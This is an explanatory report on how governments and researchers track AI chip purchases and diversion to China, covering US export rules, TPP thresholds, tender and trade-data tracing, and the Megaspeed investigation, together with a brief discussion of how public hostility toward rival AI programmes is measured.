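# Monitoring AI Chip Purchases and Public Hostility Toward Rival AI Programmes

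## What is monitored, by whom and under which rules

Monitoring rival AI programmes means gathering evidence on how much computing power another country's developers can obtain and how hostile one country's public and officials are toward the other's AI. To estimate computing power, observers follow purchases of AI chips, the processors that companies such as Nvidia build for training and running AI models. They try to learn who orders the chips, where they end up and who uses them. To gauge hostility, observers study opinion surveys, press coverage and official statements. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States and China. The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, so it has to find out whether those sales have stopped.

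### Chips, servers and data centres

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the chip others are usually compared with. Operators typically mount eight chips in a server, a computer that also contains ordinary processors, memory and network links. A data centre is a building with a large power supply and cooling, where operators connect hundreds or thousands of servers so that they can work on one model.

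Analysts take chip purchases as a sign of what a programme can do because it is fairly simple to calculate how much computation the chips can perform. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's top speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. At the same 40% rate, a company with 10,000 H100s can pass that threshold in about a month, while one with 500 would need more than a year and a half.

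Chip purchases are an imperfect guide to AI capability, though. A company may use its chips to rank videos or adverts. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and chips that a country makes for itself can't be counted at a border. A developer may also rent chips instead of buying them, in which case the purchase appears under another company's name, often in another country. US officials spent much of 2026 on the problem of rented chips.

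US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast and its TPP hardly changes, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting speeds for shorter numbers. Nvidia also publishes a speed twice as high that relies on skipping zeros, but this does not count under the rules. Analysts outside government tend to prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed fleet as the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and makes it roughly 2.3 H100e.

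TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40% faster, which matters a good deal when a company runs a trained model for users.

### Dislike, threat and support for measures

Chip counts don't show what the chips' owner or its rival intends to do, so analysts also study attitudes. A government faces less political risk from sanctions or a military AI build-up if it expects the public to support them, and officials who believe that a rival programme is dangerous may act without public demand. Policy can also shape attitudes, since leaders who have already chosen a policy try to persuade the public to support it.

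The word "hostility" covers three attitudes that writers often fail to distinguish. The first is dislike of the rival country, which pollsters measure by asking whether people view it favourably. The second is the belief that the country's AI programme threatens jobs, privacy or the military balance. The third is support for measures against the programme, such as a ban on selling it chips or using its apps.

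Disliking a rival country, being alarmed by its AI and favouring a particular policy need not go together, even in ordinary cases. Someone may detest the Chinese government and think its AI second-rate. An engineer may admire the Chinese developer DeepSeek and be alarmed by it for that reason. Officials who agree about a threat can still disagree about what to do. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China, arguing that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. Some members of Congress saw the same rivalry and wanted the sales banned.

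Support for measures is the closest of the three to policy, so it is probably the best for predicting what a government will do. It also depends the most on question wording, because people answer differently when a question names a particular measure and its cost. General dislike is easier to track over decades, but it may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Intelligence and cooperative verification

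Intelligence here means information that an observer gathers without the target's consent. It includes what states collect with their own satellites and sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Cooperative verification means checks that the monitored party has agreed to, such as declarations and inspections. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections.

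Intelligence and inspections both have weaknesses. A state that shows its intelligence to the other side may reveal how it was collected, and a state that accepts inspections will usually let inspectors into only the sites it has declared.

Monitoring under export controls is only partly consensual. When a data centre in Malaysia admits an American inspector, both the data centre and Malaysia have consented. The data centre usually does so because it wants to keep buying American chips, and its cooperation lasts only as long as it wants more of them. But the inspector is trying to gauge China's access to computing power, and China has not agreed to the inspection. China therefore has no stake in the accuracy of the result, which would matter if the United States and China ever wanted to use it to negotiate limits.

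### The observers

In the United States, the central body is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It decides on licences and sends agents to check on buyers. Intelligence agencies supply BIS and the rest of the government with information that rarely becomes public. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that senators have proposed that Congress review licences for chip sales to China and that the Commerce Department track chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying where exported chips are, is part of the same effort in Congress.

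Allied and transit countries hold records that Washington lacks. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia were sent on to other destinations in breach of declarations or rules. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese authorities monitor the same trade for their own reasons. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip that the company sold in China.

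Chipmakers know their direct customers but often not their customers' customers. Nvidia keeps a list of companies it will not sell to. In June 2025 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or place the rules do not allow. Outside government and industry, research groups such as Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security publish estimates of chip stocks and smuggling, and journalists interview traders and read court papers. Pollsters and academics do most of the published research on attitudes toward rival AI programmes.

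Most of these observers have a stake in what they report. A chipmaker loses revenue when it finds a customer it should not supply. An agency that wants a larger budget has reason to describe smuggling as widespread, while a transit country has reason to call it rare.

### The US rules from 2022 to early 2026

The American controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then sold versions of its chips in China with slower chip-to-chip links, which kept them under the limits. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) closed that route by dropping the link-speed test and making total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. It controlled chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. The 2023 rule also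 covered companies headquartered in China that took delivery elsewhere. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 repeating that the requirement applied wherever the firm was, so Chinese firms had evidently kept buying abroad.

Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China even the H20, a chip the company had slowed down for the Chinese market. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a filing that month. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

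President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200, and the following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications for it case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the H200 qualifies and the B200 does not. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include a cap on the volume going to China, set at 50% of US sales of the same product. Unlike a simple ban, this cap can be enforced only by counting chips in both countries.

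### The rule of November 2026

By then rental was the harder problem. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country. Lawyers call this remote access, meaning that the customer uses the chips over a network without taking possession of them.

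BIS responded with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and remains open for comment until 19 January 2027. Under one part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports every month. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), these reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS thus gets a monthly record of the exempt trade, but relies on exporters to supply it.

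The other part applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. This covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" legally includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping.

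The drafters foresaw several ways around the control. Data centres that share workloads count as one. The control also covers computing power for a customer outside the listed countries if that customer trains or supplies models for someone inside them, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A data centre that takes on Chinese clients after its chips have arrived needs permission at that point. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such clients have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The control excludes commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts, but not anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

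An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes about 758 of them to reach 12,000,000 TPP. The news site TechCrunch put the figure at roughly 750 H100s or H200s. If the H100s are installed in eight-chip servers, a data centre exceeds the threshold with its 95th server. With B200s, 334 chips are enough.

That is a small fleet by the standards of leading developers, but it is enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported that fully training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links and the same TPP. A customer with 758 such chips could repeat the run in about five months. Training at today's frontier would require going far above the threshold.

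It is less clear whose use counts toward the total. The National Law Review's summary describes access for "a company" from the listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes access for "companies", and the firm lists how use is aggregated as a key issue for public comment. If ten unrelated Chinese clients each rent 100 H100s in one building, the operator is over the limit if their use is added together, but far below it if each client is counted separately. Under either reading, an outside observer cannot tell from the building's estimated size whether the operator is over the limit, because that depends on who rents the chips.

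BIS has also claimed that renting of this kind has broken the rules since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier guidance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that providing computational capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, and adds that BIS had backed a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A rental contract from 2024 may therefore record a violation if BIS is right, but if its critics are right, the contract records lawful business and any count of violations that includes it is too high.

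### Detection rates and false positives

Any method of finding diverted chips misses some diversions and flags some lawful shipments. The detection rate is the share of diversions it finds, and a false positive is a lawful shipment it flags. In an invented example with 1,000 shipments, 20 of them diverted, a method that finds 80% of the diversions and flags 5% of the lawful shipments would find 16 diversions, miss 4 and produce 49 false positives.

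| | Diverted | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three-quarters of the shipments the method flags are lawful, because lawful shipments are so much more common than diverted ones. On a route where 200 shipments in 1,000 are diverted, the same method would flag 160 diverted shipments and 40 lawful ones, so four flags in five would be correct. This is a fair statistical argument for concentrating on a few high-risk countries, as BIS has done, provided the risk there is higher and smugglers do not move to another route.

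Investigators know which shipments they flagged and, after enough work, which flags were right, but they never see the rest of the table. They cannot tell the four missed diversions from lawful shipments. Sixteen confirmed cases are therefore equally consistent with 20 diversions and a detection rate of 80%, or 160 diversions and a rate of 10%.

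## Tracing purchases through tenders, trade data and company records

Researchers outside government usually start with the buyers, because Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases. The United States forbids unlicensed exports of the best chips to China, but GZERO Media notes that nothing bars local vendors from selling them there. A university that buys one therefore has little legal reason to hide the purchase. Researchers look for a chip model in the purchase notice, identify the seller, and search trade data for shipments to that seller or its affiliates. Finally, they check each link against a record that someone else made for another purpose.

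### From a notice to a chip

A public purchase produces several documents, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. A notice of intent or a call for bids records only what the buyer wants. An award notice gives the winning seller and usually the price, and a contract may add delivery terms. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) gives examples from a database that the research firm Exovera sells. In April 2024 a research institute in Guangdong awarded a Shenzhen supplier a contract for ten H100s. That July a logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, announced that it intended to buy servers with four H100s. The military notice is evidence only of demand, although Burgiss treats both cases as procurement.

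A contract award gives some assurance of delivery. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Suppliers can still default or substitute another product, and The Wire China cautions in *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* that award notices do not show whether the goods arrived.

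Software can download tender notices in bulk and search them for names such as "A100" or "H100". Some notices give only specifications and take more interpretation. According to the website Live in the Future, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, studied Chinese universities that asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. No Chinese chip in production matched that figure and the H200 did, so the analysts concluded that the universities wanted H200s. Their conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since Nvidia also made a 141-gigabyte version of the slower H20.

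### From the seller to a shipment

The winning seller is often a small, little-known reseller. Researchers look it up in China's company register, or in a commercial database such as WireScreen, to find its owners, directors, founding date and address. Shared details can reveal links that firms don't publicise. The Wire China found a server company whose website licence number belonged to Hygon, a chip firm on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The same three names appear on the company's ten recent patent applications and on patents from Hygon's largest shareholder. The licence number is strong evidence because a ministry issues it to a particular holder. Matching names are weaker evidence, though three together are unlikely to be a coincidence. A shared office complex, which The Wire China uses to connect some other firms, is weaker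 still.

Even a firm link between a seller and Nvidia does not show what goods a contract covered. The Wire China compared Nvidia's public directory of Chinese partners with award notices and found that at least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers with military ties. One partner replied that none of its deals with such buyers included Nvidia products, which the notices alone can't confirm or refute.

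Trade data may help fill the gap. Data firms compile customs declarations from countries that release them, and an entry typically gives the exporter, the recipient, the date, a customs code, a declared value and a short description. The code is of little use because heading 8471 in the international system of customs codes covers data-processing machines in general, including both AI servers and office laptops. Physical appearance is no better a guide. CSET researchers quoted in Defense One (2022) wrote that chips in transit "do not carry an easily observable signature". Anyone using the data therefore has to rely on the shipper's description.

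Trade records often describe goods too vaguely to show whether they include restricted chips. WireScreen traced semiconductors and servers from a Chinese reseller to Russian companies, and the reseller had advertised restricted Nvidia servers to Russian customers. But the records did not identify the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

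Some shipment descriptions are wrong. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traces six shipments, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One shipment from Malaysia was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but no such product exists. GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand, and the H100 is a data-centre chip. All Eyes on Wagner suspects deliberate obfuscation, but a clerical error seems at least as likely, because someone trying to hide an H100 would be unlikely to write "H100" on the form. The group could not find the Chinese recipient, only its address in a technology zone in Chengdu. That address is weak evidence for the group's suggestion that the chips probably benefited a Huawei computing centre in the city.

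A good second source is independent of the first. For Bloomberg's *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reporters read filings in which a Shanghai company pledged a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. They entered a serial number from the filings into a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer, Gigabyte, and a model name matching a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. A lender and a manufacturer had separately recorded the same machine. Bloomberg could not establish how it reached China because Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

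### Tender studies from 2022 to 2026

Before the controls, researchers used such searches to measure China's dependence on American chips. *Silicon Twist*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and probably none of the 97 needed an export licence at the time. None of the seven vendors CSET identified was on US lists of restricted end users.

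After October 2022, a tender could point to a breach of the controls, but only if the chip had entered China after it was banned. In April 2024, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reviewed hundreds of tenders and found that ten Chinese institutions had obtained restricted chips from 11 little-known sellers between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after the US widened its ban. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers were using up old stock. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions, which may well have been true of some of them.

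Later that year C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, worked with The New York Times on more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. In trade data, it also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan with labels that named restricted chips, and that had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The similarity does not prove that restricted chips reached Beijing, but the trade data suggested a possible route, which the tenders could not.

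More recent studies cover more of the military and its suppliers. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen and mapped 374 companies, including shell firms and sellers of computing time. Some of the records described servers that contained American chips as domestic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, the study found some 500 instances in which military units sought Nvidia hardware. These shouldn't be read as 500 violations, because many were attempts to buy and the records, which run from 2019 to 2025, begin about three years before the controls.

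Tenders can also show what a military wants AI for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the machine translations against the Chinese. The requests include software to support command decisions and to detect American ships. Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

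The latest reviews cover rented chips more closely. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified seven universities seeking H200s, including Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001. Bloomberg could not tell whether any had succeeded. In November Reuters reported from a review of 26 records that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school had awarded two contracts in January, totalling 882,700 yuan, each for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s. In October the university's management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. A study that counts only purchased chips therefore misses much of the computing power such a university can use, and the rental records rarely show where the servers are.

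### The C4ADS study of September 2026

C4ADS (2026) combined the methods in a study published on 9 September 2026. It used Chinese government records to find buyers, Southeast Asian trade data to find shipments and company records to find owners. C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

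C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought under contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, for 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million). The buyers were in cities from Beijing to Kunming. Many of the chips were single lines in large orders covering several vendors' products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers, but that is fewer than the number in the one rack that Bloomberg found through a loan filing.

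C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so the identification of the model is usually sound. Whether each chip changed hands is less certain. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on this part of the study, gives four examples:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. C4ADS checked the supplier in company records and found that it belonged to a state-linked conglomerate and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026.
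- Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but had not yet awarded the contract.
- Peking University Health Science Centre awarded a contract for an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server. The listing names no AI chip.
- Minzu University of China awarded a contract for a facial recognition server, again with no chip named.

Only the first example is an awarded contract for a named, restricted AI chip. In the fact sheet, C4ADS does not say whether the Shanghai tender counts toward the 56. C4ADS's total works out at about 213,000 yuan a chip, which is at least plausible, since the purchases in Reuters' review ranged from roughly 81,000 yuan for an A100 to 437,000 for an H200. C4ADS also writes that the universities used their academic status to justify imports, but a contract with a Chinese reseller is poor evidence for that, because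 in such a deal the university imports nothing itself.

In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It again relied on explicit descriptions, here of A100s, H100s and chips from the AD102 series, which Nvidia uses in the RTX 4090 among other products. Tom's Hardware reports that two Hong Kong companies were the main recipients and that one of them accounted for $8.7 million on a single day in March 2025. That is about 65% of the total value, so the "consistent pattern" C4ADS describes depends heavily on one day's entries.

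C4ADS also noticed that some valuable shipments had no entries for weight, freight or insurance, and that some declared values were suspiciously round. These are reasons to distrust the paperwork and the dollar total that C4ADS calculated from it. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam may be ordinary business, but the onward shipment to Hong Kong is suspicious.

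Megaspeed, the company suspected of diversion, reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS traced its ownership from a Chinese gaming company to a Singapore firm that bought it in 2023. In between, a Chinese businesswoman was briefly a major shareholder. C4ADS could not establish who owns the Singapore firm and concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Tom's Hardware mistakenly presents the $4.6 billion as hardware that reached China. C4ADS gives it as the value of Megaspeed's imports, and company registers do not record where imported chips went next.

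### One trace, step by step

Tracing a purchase from a Chinese contract to a foreign shipment requires all of these records. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* describes one such trace, and The Wire China adds details about the supplier from company records. The account below omits the companies' names.

| Step | Evidence | Fact or inference |
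|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese universities and state firms ordered high-performance computers from a new supplier | Contracts and procurement records | Fact |
| 2. A local government owns the supplier, which registered in February 2025 | Company register | Fact |
| 3. The supplier has ties to a server maker on the Entity List | An address in the same office complex as the server maker's subsidiary | Inference, weak when taken alone |
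| 4. A manufacturer in Malaysia shipped expensive, unlabelled servers to the supplier | Trade records | Fact, if the declarations are true |
| 5. The server maker's foreign subsidiaries had sent technology to that manufacturer | Trade records | Fact, if the declarations are true |
| 6. The servers contained restricted Nvidia chips | High prices, and the origin in step 5 | Inference |
| 7. The universities and state firms received those same servers | The supplier appears in both sets of records | Inference |

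Steps 4 and 5 make the link in step 3 more believable, since the trade records connect the two companies independently of the address. Step 6 matters most for export control but has the weakest evidence. A high price rules out a basic office server but doesn't identify the chip inside. Even if the servers contained Nvidia chips, some could be lawful. The Wire China cites a report that the supplier had won a licence to buy H200s. Such a licence would not by itself permit sales to a university on the Entity List, so whether a sale is lawful depends on the buyer as well as the chip.

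Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. In a hypothetical case, if an analyst is 80% sure of step 6 and, given that step 6 is right, 70% sure of step 7, the chance that both are right is 56%, assuming the earlier steps are correct. A serial number from the delivered server, matched to a shipping or warranty record, would strengthen the case more than another dozen tenders would.

### Missing records and the lower bound

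C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and it is surely right. Its tender search covered about six months and counted only chips named in a document. Classified purchases do not appear in public databases, and some public notices conceal the buyer, which The Wire China says generally indicates a sensitive state body. Private companies, including China's largest AI developers, have no general duty to publish tenders.

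However, the 56 chips are a lower bound only on what public notices reveal. Some contracts may not have been completed, and some chips may have entered China before they were banned, so the number smuggled for these buyers could be lower than 56. The number smuggled into China as a whole is very likely far higher. Adding the $1.7 million in tenders to the $13.4 million in shipments could count some chips twice, because a chip that crossed the border in 2025 may appear in a university contract a few months later.

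Probasco and colleagues report that the military requests they studied are no longer accessible online. They quote the requests without citing individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive, and invite readers to contact them with questions. For three of the four examples in its fact sheet, C4ADS refers readers to its own data holdings, which are available on request. This caution is understandable, but it means outsiders must take much of this research on trust.

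Once foreign researchers publish what they found in a database, Chinese officials have an obvious motive to close it, and a buyer can hide a purchase almost as well by leaving out the model name. It is harder to show that this has happened, because Probasco and colleagues do not explain why the requests went offline, and websites may routinely remove old notices. Publicity has not deterred every buyer, since Northwestern Polytechnical posted its H200 purchase on its own website in October 2026, after more than four years of such studies. Still, the possibility of concealment makes trends very hard to interpret. If next year's search finds half as many chips, institutions may have bought fewer or only published less. Researchers can at least preserve the evidence they find by saving dated copies as they collect it.

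An analyst cannot scale the 56 chips up to a national total without the detection rate, which the tenders don't include. A rate of one in ten would imply 560 chips, and one in 1,000 would imply 56,000. The rate must also differ greatly between a university and a private cloud company, so no single multiplier would work for both. For this reason, published totals come from models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases, not a sum of confirmed ones, while Epoch AI runs simulations based on indictments and press investigations.

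## Licences, site inspections and criminal investigations

Researchers outside government can trace a chip only through published records. Officials can demand unpublished records, visit a buyer's premises if the host country agrees, seize goods, and draw on the work of intelligence agencies. These powers give them better evidence than tenders can, but don't always establish where the chips went. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company suspected of diversion, since 2024. By early December 2026 they had announced no charges, and the public still did not know how many of its chips, if any, had gone to China.

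### What officials can demand

A company that applies for an export licence has to tell BIS who is buying the chips, who will use them, how many are being sold and what they are for. Lying in an application is an offence, which gives applicants some reason to tell the truth, and agents can check their answers later. Smugglers have little reason to apply, though, so licence files mainly cover trade that exporters are willing to disclose.

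Officials can also get information from the manufacturer. US exporters must keep their sales records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. A request can cover indirect sales, so investigators may examine a reseller's purchases before they contact the reseller, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out. Prosecutors can also issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony. They have sent Nvidia several about Megaspeed and servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness in these cases, not a suspect.

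Private messages can provide evidence of what an exporter knew, which trade data lack. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes court records in which a man allegedly drafts a pitch for partners to move Nvidia chips to China and his associate tells him to delete every mention of China. Prosecutors allege that the pair's group had earlier ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, so nothing crossed a border and no customs database would contain the attempt.

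Investigators can read serial numbers directly from seized hardware. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments that they thought likely to be diverted. These were physical devices packed with the goods, unlike the software that Nvidia and others have developed for locating chips. A tracker is better evidence of a shipment's route than a customs form, but officials must already suspect the shipment to put one in it.

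Informants can describe arrangements that nobody wrote down. In 2025 two US senators proposed paying them a share of any fines resulting from their tips. An informant may be a competitor or a defendant hoping for a lighter sentence, so investigators look for documents that support the informant's account. Intelligence agencies can also supply intercepted communications.

### Approvals and deliveries

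US law keeps licence applications confidential, but Congress can obtain them. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for chip sales to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped.

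An approval only permits a sale. The buyer still has to place a firm order and pay, the manufacturer has to have chips to sell, and the Chinese authorities have to let them in. When Washington first announced it would allow H200 sales, there were already reports that Beijing would limit imports, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China, so many of the approved chips may never arrive.

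Counting approvals as deliveries would greatly inflate an estimate of China's computing power. Figures from Epoch AI imply that by the end of 2025 China had lawfully imported or made about 1.2 million H100e. If most of the approved chips were H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, counting them as delivered would raise that total by roughly 70%. The licence files are better evidence of demand, since they name the buyers, but they may overstate it because an applicant loses little by asking for more chips than it expects to buy.

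### Megaspeed from 2024 to 2026

The Commerce and Justice Departments published an outline of the Megaspeed case on 16 November 2026. According to Business Today's summary of their joint statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity, which the departments did not describe. Megaspeed's purchases alone would have attracted attention. The company was founded in 2023 and held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, but it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

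A BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. According to Sky News Arabia's summary of The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, US officials worried that Nvidia equipment still in its boxes could easily be sent elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. The equipment could also have been boxed for an ordinary reason, since new data centres often receive servers before they have the power to run them. After the visit, US officials raised their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

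In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month BIS agents and Singaporean police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and carried out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are in the place and put to the use that the buyer declared. The Americans needed Singapore's help because they have no police powers there. A Singaporean minister had promised in February that customs officers would assist foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits", according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

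Although Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, it was still telling journalists in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. Customs data show that another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed in November, five months after the "no sell" listing, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). The batch may have come from orders that Nvidia's partners had already accepted, but neither Nvidia nor the two departments have publicly explained it.

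The Justice Department had taken over the case as a criminal investigation by the end of 2025. Members of Congress have since criticised the handover. In a separate inquiry, Singapore police did not find enough evidence that Megaspeed's founder had made false representations when buying servers, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. They did conclude that she had knowingly given false information to play down her role in the company, and gave her a stern warning. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people.

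On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a committee of members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on these listings. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Federal Register (2024).

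The committee does not have to prove that a company has diverted anything. BIS justified these additions by citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The list also includes a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

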